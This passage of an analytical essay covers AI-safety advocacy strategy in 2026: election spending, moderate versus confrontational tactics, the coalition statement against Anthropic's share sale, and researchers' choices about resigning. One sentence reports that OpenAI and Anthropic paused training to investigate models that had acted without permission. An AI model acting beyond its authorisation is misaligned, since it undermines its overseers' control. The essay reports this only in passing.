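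The public had become less friendly to AI. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Earlier in the year, Rogelberg had reported a survey that ranked AI 29th among 39 issues, but the two polls asked different questions, and opinion may have changed between them. Someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills does not necessarily support laws against AI catastrophes.

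### The trouble with backing both parties

Public First supports candidates from both parties because it wants AI safety to have defenders whichever party is in power. Four of the Republicans it backed lost: Singer, Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, and Rhett Marques in Alabama. The main exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who won, but the crypto industry had also spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, so Public First can claim only part of the credit.

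These losses do not show that Republican voters reject AI safety. The four lost in a year when many Republicans lost, and a general election is weak evidence of what a party's own voters want. In June, Doug Fiefia won his race for the Utah state senate after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. Republicans with secure seats may be better partners than those in close races because they are more likely to survive a bad year. But they need less help, so a super PAC has less to offer them.

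Campaigners still need some Republican support, because even a Democratic Congress will face the filibuster and President Donald Trump's veto. Spending by groups skeptical of AI could make that support harder to win. By late October these groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats (Rouhandeh 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). A Republican who favors AI safety laws could reasonably wonder whether the people promoting them also want Republicans to lose. The effective altruists who opposed running candidates in 2022 had given a similar warning.

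### From 2022 to 2028

Campaigners had found a better candidate by 2026. Bores had held local office and passed an important law, and he lost by 4 points, while Flynn had lost by about 19. This fits the advice that followed Flynn's defeat but is hardly a fair test of it, because AI was much more prominent in 2026 than pandemic prevention had been in 2022, and the industry's attacks gave Bores a national profile.

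They also repeated some of what had gone wrong in Oregon. Donors in one industry again supplied an enormous amount of outside money, so opponents could question whose interests the candidate would serve. Lasher did so on election night, when he said he would take no cues from either of the "two big AI companies" interested in the seat. In both races, campaigners also spent heavily to beat a well-connected Democrat who did not oppose their cause.

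The biggest change between the two elections was the purpose of the spending. Flynn's supporters wanted one person in Congress who would work on their issue. Public First also wants politicians it has never funded to believe that supporting AI safety will help them, which makes its campaign spending a form of lobbying. Carson told CNBC that the network planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms.

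All the main groups say they will return in 2028. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and describes its work as a "multi-cycle effort". Hashim and Irwin expect it to become more partisan, which would end its attempt to win allies in both parties. Carson said after the midterms that Public First had shown its "might". Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI money "politically toxic". If it succeeds, candidates may also become reluctant to accept help from Public First, whose largest known donor is an AI company.

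## After a defeat, should a movement moderate or escalate?

By November 2026, Anthropic was the largest known donor to the groups campaigning for stricter AI laws. By then, protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters were displaying messages against its share sale, according to *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026). Some campaigners hoped to keep the most careful AI companies ahead of the rest, while others wanted every company to stop.

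The words "moderate" and "radical" can describe either how much a movement demands or how confrontational it is, which are separate choices. Carrie Chapman Catt and Alice Paul both wanted a suffrage amendment, but only Paul was willing to picket the White House for it. A movement that has just lost can change its demands, its methods or both.

| | Conventional methods | Confrontational methods |
|---|---|---|
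| **Limited demand** | Scott Wiener negotiates SB 53 with California's governor. | Just Stop Oil blocks British roads to end new oil and gas licences. |
| **Full demand** | Scientists sign a letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. | Stop AI blocks the doors of OpenAI's office to demand a permanent ban. |

### Asking for less

Modest bills are more likely to pass, and they can create institutions that did not exist before. California's SB 53 and SB 243 are examples. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #138 Part 2* that in autumn 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a fairly strong bill to protect children from AI, and signed the weaker SB 243. The weaker law requires chatbot operators to have procedures to keep their chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content. Chatbots must also tell minors every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Child-safety advocates had disagreed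 about whether SB 243 was too timid to support.

Its supporters could hope to strengthen it later. The best precedent is probably the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It originally required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Members could speed up existing cuts without every country ratifying a new agreement. Manufacturers had also found substitutes, so complying cost less than many had feared.

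Governments needed a new treaty to extend the 1963 test ban to underground tests, and the weapons laboratories had no substitute for testing that they trusted. A campaigner considering a modest AI bill could therefore ask who will be able to tighten it and whether compliance is likely to get cheaper.

### Asking for everything

Those who prefer the full demand think a modest request understates the danger. If campaigners say a technology might kill everyone and then ask only for a reporting form, a legislator may reasonably conclude they do not mean it. A large demand can also make smaller ones look reasonable, and it shows supporters what the smaller ones are for.

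Another worry is that safety policies can make a company look safer than it is. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has said that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She thinks the company focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from systems already in use. Many campaigners against existential risk would disagree with her about catastrophes but share her worry about false reassurance.

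Some half-measures also remove much less than half of the danger. A law that makes five developers careful but leaves a sixth reckless might reduce the risk only slightly. Modest steps are easier to justify when each one prevents some harm by itself. For example, a rule that keeps one dangerous biological recipe out of a chatbot is still useful if other rules fail.

### From a pause to a prohibition

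In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for six months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Musk founded an AI company that same year. Developers continued anyway, and their systems are now far more powerful, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes.

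The letter failed in its immediate aim, but it may have helped the longer campaign. About 60% of Americans in a 2023 poll supported the pause. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They did not have to commit to anything specific, which must have made signing easier. ChatGPT's recent success was also making people take AI more seriously, so we cannot credit the letter with all of this change.

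In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called instead for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field.

Instead of a six-month pause, the institute was now asking for a ban on superintelligence that might last for decades, but the ban was narrower in scope. It would leave companies free to improve and sell many kinds of AI, whereas the pause would have stopped work on the next generation of ordinary products.

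Roussel and colleagues report that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The idea is popular in principle, but the figure doesn't measure how many people would still support a ban if it meant slower medical research or an advantage for China.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. Many critics accept that everyone might be better off if all countries stopped, but think each country would gain by cheating.

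Roussel and colleagues use game theory to argue that whether a movement should moderate or escalate after a defeat depends on how bad governments think losing control of AI would be. In their model, two states choose whether to race or pause, and a state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, so they have an interest in the answer.

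A simplified calculation shows why it matters how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose a safe win is worth 1 to a state, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. Suppose also that the rival pauses, and that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe but otherwise guarantees victory. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C on average, which is negative once C is above about 5.7. A government that thought a catastrophe would be six times as bad as victory is good should therefore prefer a safe loss to racing.

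The answer can change if the rival keeps racing, because the danger then remains even if the first state pauses. In the full model, two evenly matched states are especially likely to race, since each fears that the other will win. In another case, the leader pauses and the state behind it races to catch up. The model therefore supports working to convince several governments of the danger together. It gives much less support to the hope that others would follow if one country stopped. The paper also describes the room for a moratorium as currently limited.

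### MIRI gives up on research first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, spent most of its first two decades trying to work out how to make a highly capable AI pursue the goals its designers intended. In late 2020 it told supporters that its main line of research had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought researchers were very unlikely to solve the problem in time. It now wanted governments to impose a worldwide halt on the development of the most advanced AI.

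MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. In September 2025 he and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They demanded about as much as anyone in the movement, but they used a book, interviews and meetings with officials to do it.

This change followed a failure in research, so it is not a clear example of a movement becoming more radical after a political defeat. Organisations can also draw opposite conclusions from the same technical problem. If researchers are unlikely to make superintelligence safe in time, an organisation can seek a ban, as MIRI did, or try to give the most careful developers as much time and money as possible.

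### Stop the companies or help the careful ones?

That disagreement became much more public in autumn 2026. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September drew attention to the risk of extinction, and company chief executives called for a slowdown. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026) reports that the technology industry was divided over the idea. Some of the companies were now asking for a coordinated slowdown, which was close to what campaigners had asked for in 2023.

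Some campaigners thought companies should stop without waiting for each other, a position that became known as SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). The writer Scott Alexander supported a global pause but argued against making SURA the movement's main strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that people who might be helping to kill everyone need a very good reason to continue. He also thought the two sides differed less in practice than it first seemed.

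The case for continuing to develop AI depends on how a company compares with its rivals. Fortune (2026) reports that a departing researcher understood Anthropic's theory to be that it has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely, because no other company will be as responsible. A leading company can also study the newest models and speak to governments with more authority than one that has left the field.

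Suppose a careful company has a 40% chance of building superintelligence first. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if it wins and 20% if a rival does, so the overall risk is 16%. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, a rival will win and the risk rises to 20%. Stopping is better if it brings the risk below 16%, by slowing the rivals or persuading governments to act. These numbers are invented, but they show where the two sides differ. People who want the company to lead doubt that its departure would change much. Their opponents doubt that it is so much safer, or think that its presence makes everyone go faster.

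On November 18, the day before Anthropic went public, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". The Center for AI Safety says in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it "joined" this coalition, but its newsletter says it led the effort.

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the centre's charges against Anthropic. The company warns about AI that improves itself but presents its work on such AI to investors as an advantage. In February 2026 it dropped its promises to pause development unilaterally, and the centre says it also lobbied to weaken safety bills.

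The signers had very different reasons for objecting to the company. Soares and the leaders of the protest group PauseAI want development to stop. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signers agreed on little except the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance serves the greater good.

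The signers accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a phrase that probably helped to hold this group together because it could mean rules that are too weak or too strict. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the investor David Sacks had accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. The Center for AI Safety thinks the company tried to weaken the rules. People with either complaint could sign, but they would struggle to write a law together.

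In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) argued more carefully than the statement did. He said he was unsure whether it could be right to build a dangerous technology because somebody else would do it worse, but he thought anyone who made that choice must do everything possible to change the circumstances that forced it. He accused Amodei of avoiding the question when an interviewer asked whether AI could kill all humans. This criticism applies even if Anthropic is right about its rivals.

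Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead.

An Anthropic spokesperson had answered similar criticism in September by saying the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology. This is evidence about how its safeguards compare with other firms', but many of the signers think no firm's are good enough.

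In October, Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejected the idea that companies warn about extinction to sell products or get favourable rules. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. He also noted that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good answer to the charge that the warnings are insincere, but a weaker one to Soares's complaint that people with sincere fears are racing anyway.

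Mowshowitz (2026) took a middle position in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, three weeks before the statement. He argued that a company could be the best available and still not be good enough. He praised some of the company's costly decisions but thought a leaked bill it had drafted was not clearly better than passing nothing, because the bill would have preempted so much state law.

The statement did not stop the share sale. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, and that the statement had over 1,000 signers by November 24. Its organisers can hardly have expected to prevent the sale with a day's notice. A more realistic aim was to stop staff, journalists and legislators from treating Anthropic as proof that the race can be run safely, and it is too early to know whether they succeeded.

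### What disruptive protest does to the moderates

The evidence about methods is firmer than the evidence about demands, although it comes from movements for other causes. A radical flank may help moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole movement look bad.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, published in 2022. One was about animal rights and the other, which they had registered in advance, was about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers varied the other group's demands and tactics, kept the description of the moderate group the same, and then measured support for the moderate group.

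Support for the moderates rose when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderates seemed less extreme by comparison, and participants identified with them more. Radical demands did not raise support for the moderates, so the experiments give little support to the common belief that an extreme demand makes a modest one more popular, at least in the short term. Participants were rating groups they had just read about, so the experiments cannot show how many would change their vote or how they would feel after months of disruption.

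Ostarek and colleagues (2024) studied a Just Stop Oil protest in November 2022, when supporters climbed gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic over four days. They surveyed a representative panel of 1,415 people in Britain before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have come to identify with Friends of the Earth and support it.

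The rise of 2.6 percentage points amounts to about 37 people in the sample. The study had no comparison group of people who had not heard about the protest. A United Nations climate summit also opened the day before the blockade began, and it may have led some people to think more about climate change. The study is better evidence that a week of disruption did not badly damage a moderate group than that disruption caused the whole increase.

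Disruptive protest usually reduces support for the group that carries it out. In a 2020 paper, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff reported six experiments in which people gave less support to movements that used more extreme protest. About two thirds of Britons had an unfavourable view of Just Stop Oil in 2023, according to YouGov. These results are compatible with the radical flank studies if the public can tell the groups apart. A movement with only one well-known organisation has no moderate group that could gain support.

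### Groups that changed their methods

Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group, became famous for blocking roads and bridges. Police made more than 1,000 arrests during its London protests in April 2019, and Parliament declared a climate emergency on May 1. School strikes were drawing attention to the climate at the same time, so the blockades were only one possible cause of the declaration.

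On 1 January 2023 the group said it would temporarily stop using public disruption as its main tactic, because it wanted larger crowds and better relations with other organisations. That April it held four days of lawful protest around Parliament with many other groups. Organisers said about 60,000 people came, fewer than the 100,000 they had hoped for. The change in tactics had brought in allies, but the government did not accept their demands, and in July it promised more than 100 new oil and gas licences. Nobody can say whether another blockade would have persuaded it.

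Just Stop Oil did the opposite and continued its disruptive protests. In July 2024 a judge sentenced five people who had planned the M25 protest to between four and five years in prison, though the Court of Appeal later reduced the sentences. In March 2025 the group announced it would end its direct action, saying the government had adopted its demand to stop issuing new licences.

The Labour Party had promised this before it won the 2024 election, but its leader, Keir Starmer, had repeatedly condemned the protesters, and the party had its own reasons to favor clean energy. The group might have stopped because it had won, because its members were exhausted, or because the consequences of continuing had become too severe. Its demand was also narrow enough for a government to meet while rejecting the group's methods.

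AI protesters have also divided over whether to moderate or escalate. PauseAI, founded in 2023, holds lawful protests and asks its members to contact legislators. Members of Stop AI began blocking the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco office in 2024, and police arrested several of them. In September 2025 one activist went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and another outside Google DeepMind in London. The London activist's method was severe but his demand was rather modest. He asked DeepMind to say publicly that it would stop if the other leading companies did too.

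A year later, company leaders were calling for a coordinated slowdown. The hunger strikes may have helped make the idea familiar, but new models, security incidents and warnings from the companies' own researchers also helped.

More public attention also brought more opposition. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (September 2026), Johnston described a wave of attacks on people who had warned about AI and argued that industry insiders were promoting it. Johnston later signed the statement against Anthropic, so he is not a neutral observer, but the timing is what one would expect of counter-mobilisation.

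### Violence

The evidence against violence is stronger than the evidence against disruption. In a 2018 experiment by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, participants who read that anti-racist protesters had attacked white nationalists thought the protesters less reasonable, supported them less, and supported the white nationalists more.

Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. He estimated the effect of violent protests in 1968 using rainfall, which keeps people off the streets, and found that the violence probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points. The range is wide, and the method fails if rain influenced the vote in some other way.

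There are exceptions, such as Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019), which found that local voters became more willing to spend money on public schools after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. In 2022 experiments by Simpson and colleagues, the radical tactics that helped moderates also included violence. But better survey ratings for moderates would do little to make up for the harm if violence also led to new police powers, frightened volunteers away and gave officials a reason to refuse meetings. Violence would also injure people, which campaigners who want to protect human life have particular reason to avoid.

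Even a threat from a former member of a group can reflect badly on everyone who uses similar language about AI companies. Campaigners against AI risk are already vulnerable to this. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a report that a man formerly associated with Stop AI had threatened its employees. Stop AI said it had cut ties with him and remained committed to nonviolence.

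### Which course fits which fight

After a defeat, campaigners have a good case for asking for less if the person who blocked them would accept a smaller law, as Newsom would in 2025, and if that law would leave them free to seek more later. The case is much weaker if they must give up state powers in exchange, as in Anthropic's leaked draft, or if they would drop the part that prevents the catastrophe.

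A movement risks least by making its full demand when no vote depends on it. Scientists can sign a call for a prohibition, for example, without sinking a reporting bill. A candidate can even win an election on the full demand where voters have an immediate reason to want it. Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, reports that Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott of Texas after calling for an immediate moratorium on new data centres. Local protesters had stalled $130 billion of data-centre projects in 2026, according to *AI News Digest* (2026). But Hinojosa also ran in a very good year for Democrats, and a town that refuses a data centre may only move it elsewhere.

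Disruption is most useful for a cause that few people notice, if it has a separate moderate wing and a demand somebody can grant. AI risk was hard to ignore by late 2026, and polls already showed majorities in favor of stronger control, so more attention would probably have helped less than in 2023. Campaigners needed votes in Congress, including some from Republicans who might punish them for a blockade. The case for disruption would be stronger again if the subject dropped out of the news or companies broke their promises without anyone noticing.

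A movement can both moderate and escalate, and one person can make both a full demand and a modest one. A year after signing the call for a prohibition, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The two demands are compatible, since someone who wants a ban can also want inspectors in place until there is one.

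Opposite methods are harder to combine within one organisation. A company will be less willing to negotiate with a lobbyist whose colleagues chain its doors. Catt and Paul ran separate organisations, so each could disown the other while both pressed for the same amendment. But separation works only if outsiders recognise it and the groups do not spend most of their effort fighting each other.

The campaign against Anthropic is an unusual test of that division of labour. Some campaigners for AI laws have accepted the company's money, while others have told the public not to trust it. Both groups may gain if the criticism leads Anthropic to support stronger laws to defend its reputation. But if legislators start to dismiss any law the company supports as self-serving, the critics may have weakened a bill they wanted to pass.

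## How can one person choose between a near win and a distant goal?

A movement can have some members negotiate and others protest, so if one approach fails, the other may still work. But one person has only one career, one reputation, a limited budget and one set of contacts. If a movement needs only five of its hundred would-be candidates to win office, running may be a good plan for the movement but a bad one for most of them.

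### Small donors

After Carrick Flynn lost in Oregon, many people wondered whether their donations, and a billionaire's, had been wasted. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon*, estimated that individual effective altruists had given the campaign about $900,000. Several prominent ones gave the legal maximum of $5,800, and their enthusiasm encouraged others. Stein-Perlman thought the gifts were reasonable but disliked how people had decided to make them. Donors had discussed what Flynn might achieve in Congress much more than whether another dollar would help him win, and some people who raised doubts on the movement's forum got downvotes.

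Stein-Perlman guessed that, in a race with so much money, an extra dollar raised Flynn's chance of winning by 1 in 500 million. A $5,800 gift would then have raised it by about 1 in 86,000, and the whole $900,000 by less than 0.2 percentage points. At that rate, giving made sense only if electing him was worth more than $500 million. It could have been, because a 1% chance of getting President Biden's $65 billion pandemic plan funded would be worth $650 million if the plan was worth what it cost. A commenter put the figure for an ordinary House primary at roughly 1 in 2 million per dollar, 250 times as much. Both figures are guesses, but they suggest that choosing the right race matters far more than giving a little extra.

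Other commenters reasonably objected that one defeat could not show the gifts were a bad bet. Suppose a donor thought before the election that Flynn's chance of winning was equally likely to be 30% or 5%. His loss should lower the donor's confidence in the 30% figure only from 50% to about 42%, though losing by 19 points is stronger evidence for the 5% figure than a narrow loss would be.

It is better to judge a donation by what the donor knew at the time. One donor had interviewed two members of Flynn's staff and read about the district before giving, but did not foresee that a super PAC would spend millions, and might not have given if they had. Another commenter said that the movement's political data specialists had favoured donating early in the race but later thought donations were no longer worthwhile. Flynn may have been a good bet at the start of the race but a poor one by the end.

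Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, also gave to Flynn. In *Coming Around To Political Donations* (Kaufman, 2026), he wrote that his main lesson was to find out early whether voters like a candidate. He now treats an earlier local election win as a good sign. Alex Bores passed that test, so Kaufman gave to him too. By June 2026, Kaufman had decided to make political donations his main form of giving, although he found this "kind of depressing" because it took him further from helping the world's poorest people.

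An argument about campaign finance law changed his mind. Many wealthy donors have put their money in donor-advised funds, which can pay only charities, and charities cannot give to candidates. A billionaire can give a candidate's own campaign no more than anyone else can, $3,500 per election in 2026. Campaigns can use this "hard money" to hire staff, and they pay less than super PACs for television time. Small donors can therefore supply hard money that rich donors who have reached the limit cannot.

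Readers who replied to Kaufman were less sure that small donors could judge where to give. Ian Turner said he could check the reasoning of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, but not that of a political adviser, who has to keep the most useful information from opponents. Rachel Shu then revealed that her 2021 post, which had introduced Kaufman to the idea of small political gifts, was part of a coordinated strategy. It was meant to prepare readers for a later post asking them to support Flynn, so even a careful donor may be relying on material that a campaign arranged.

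Bores lost 17 days after Kaufman's post. A prediction market had put his chance of winning at 42%, so the loss was not very surprising. Someone who wants to change results should prefer a close race like that to a safe one.

### Donations and government jobs

American campaigns must report the name, address and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle. The Federal Election Commission puts these reports online, and the main donation websites report smaller gifts too. Donors cannot withdraw their entries.

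The law forbids managers to consider an applicant's party for most career jobs in the federal government. But a president can choose political appointees for almost any reason, and White House staff can look up a candidate's donations in minutes. In 2025 President Trump withdrew his nomination of the entrepreneur Jared Isaacman to run NASA, then complained that Isaacman had never given to a Republican. Trump was also falling out with Isaacman's ally Elon Musk, so the donations may not have been the real reason. Trump nominated Isaacman again that November, and the Senate confirmed him.

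Few applicants will get a second chance like that. A biosecurity expert who might serve under either party could lose the chance at a government job over a $3,500 donation, while a programmer with no interest in government risks very little. It may therefore be better for the expert to give to charities and the programmer to give to candidates. Giving to both parties offers some protection, but some of the money then goes to candidates the donor likes less.

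### Blunt advice or continued access

Some experts who believe AI could cause human extinction talk to officials about smaller dangers, hoping to be taken seriously and invited back. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) calls this cowardice. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning they gave was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

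Soares thinks listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief and become more likely to dismiss it. He bases this partly on reactions to advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, and a sixth did so with reservations. But praising a book is much easier than voting for a ban, and most elected officials declined to comment. At the time, no member of Congress who praised it privately would do so in public.

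Soares had told the people drafting California's SB 1047 to be more explicit about extinction. After the veto, a friend who had worked on the draft decided that this had been bad advice and that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares disagreed. Politicians such as Ted Cruz had attacked AI regulation as a gift to China, and he took this as a sign that they had never understood that the bill was about extinction. He admitted that he and his friend had each found support for what they already believed.

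Governor Newsom signed the weaker SB 53 a few months after Soares wrote this. That fits the friend's view, but Soares had been asking for stronger rules. The friend was surprised by the book's success with endorsers, but noted that bluntness working in 2025 does not mean it would have worked in 2023.

Restraint has practical advantages. An adviser whom legislative staff trust can get a clause changed before the public sees the bill, and may lose that chance by alarming the staff. One reader told Soares that people who treat a disputed belief as obvious make their listeners wonder whether they are ideologues. If an expert says that disaster is likely within three years and nothing happens, officials have a reason to ignore the next warning.

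Soares replied that he wanted the content to be plain and had nothing against politeness. An expert can tell a senator that extinction is the real worry, add that the senator need not agree, and then work on whatever they both support. Yoshua Bengio has managed something similar. He signed the call to prohibit superintelligence and briefed the United Nations Security Council about a year later. But he is one of the most famous scientists in the field, and a junior analyst cannot expect the same patience from officials.

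Civil servants have less choice, because if they contradict the government in public, they may lose their jobs and, with them, any chance to warn ministers in private.

### Staying at an AI company or leaving

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote in his statement that neither company was acting responsibly and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' abilities (full text in Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). He urged other researchers to stop telling themselves that "it's happening anyway". About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

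Two of his senior colleagues backed him but did not resign. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said that employees worried more the more senior they were. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

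Staff can therefore put public pressure on their employers without resigning. Nolan reports that, partly in response to such concerns, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated models that had acted without permission. The effect was limited because OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on August 28.

David Robinson left OpenAI about a month after Coxon resigned. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI was still relying on trial and error, even though its systems had become too powerful for that approach. He wanted AI companies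 to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

Sceptics suspected that people who leave AI companies raise moral objections only once they are rich. One proposed that anyone who resigns on moral grounds should disclose how much company stock they hold and have sold, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Disclosure would help readers judge motives, but not whether Robinson was right about OpenAI. People who stay also have a financial interest, since the companies are still paying them.

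On October 8, Bengio asked safety-minded researchers to leave their companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he granted that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also had an interest in their leaving, because he was recruiting for LawZero, his non-profit, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

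Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, said former colleagues feared that less conscientious people would take over if their companies stopped, and that they themselves might take part in enormous harm if they continued. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained that he was joining METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, because the public would not demand restraint while it could not see what the companies were doing. Coxon thought some who stayed were resigned to the race and tried to make their own part of it as safe as they could.

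The argument about replacement is stronger for some jobs than for others. Coxon's work made models more capable, so his departure probably slowed Anthropic a little, if at all. Robinson wrote safety reports, and his successor may write worse ones. OpenAI had already lost many safety researchers in 2024. Fortune (2024) lists eight people who left after the two leaders of the company's "superalignment" team. Miles Brundage, an adviser who left that autumn, thought he could be "more effective externally", according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. He may have been right about himself, but if every cautious employee reasons the same way, few will remain inside to object.

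### Which choices can a person take back?

| Person | Easier to reverse | Harder to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Small donor | Where next year's money goes | Money already given, and the public record of it |
| Outside expert | Staying quiet | A failed public prediction, or an official's lost trust |
| Civil servant | An objection made in private | A public break with the government |
| Company employee | Staying in the job | A public resignation, or work that has already sped up the race |
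| Candidate | The choice of which office to seek | The year or more spent on a losing campaign |

Donors usually recover most easily from a political defeat. Kaufman donated to Flynn's losing campaign and still had a budget when Bores ran. Bores lost an election but kept his contacts, and was running a new organisation within three months.

Company staff have more reason to try the reversible option first. Hubinger and Marks can still resign if Anthropic ignores them, whereas Coxon has already resigned, would struggle to return, and cannot make news by resigning again. Leaving can also be expensive. When Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024, he was prepared to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth rather than promise not to criticise the company, which later dropped that condition.

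But a person who keeps putting off an irreversible step may never take it. Each promotion and grant of shares makes leaving harder, and Bengio says that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. An employee who stays to influence the company could write down now what would count as failure, such as the company releasing a model against its own safety team's advice, and give a friend a copy.

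## How can one tell whether the tactic, the strategy or luck was to blame?

Campaigners who have just lost a vote need something to compare the result with, starting with how often similar campaigns lose. In Washington, most attempts to change policy fail.

### How often campaigns for change lose

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) examines ordinary lobbying instead of famous cases. Between 1999 and 2002, the researchers picked organisations from lobbying records, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing facilities, and the researchers followed each for four years.

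Policy had not changed on 68 of the issues after two years, or on 58 after four. When it did change, the change was usually large. Campaigns probably succeeded less often than these figures suggest, because on 22 issues several sides wanted different changes and could not all get their way.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, objected that four years may be too short, since change became more common with time. The objection is fair, because about 15% of the issues unchanged after two years had changed after four. If that pace continued, policy would have changed on about half of the 98 issues after six years.

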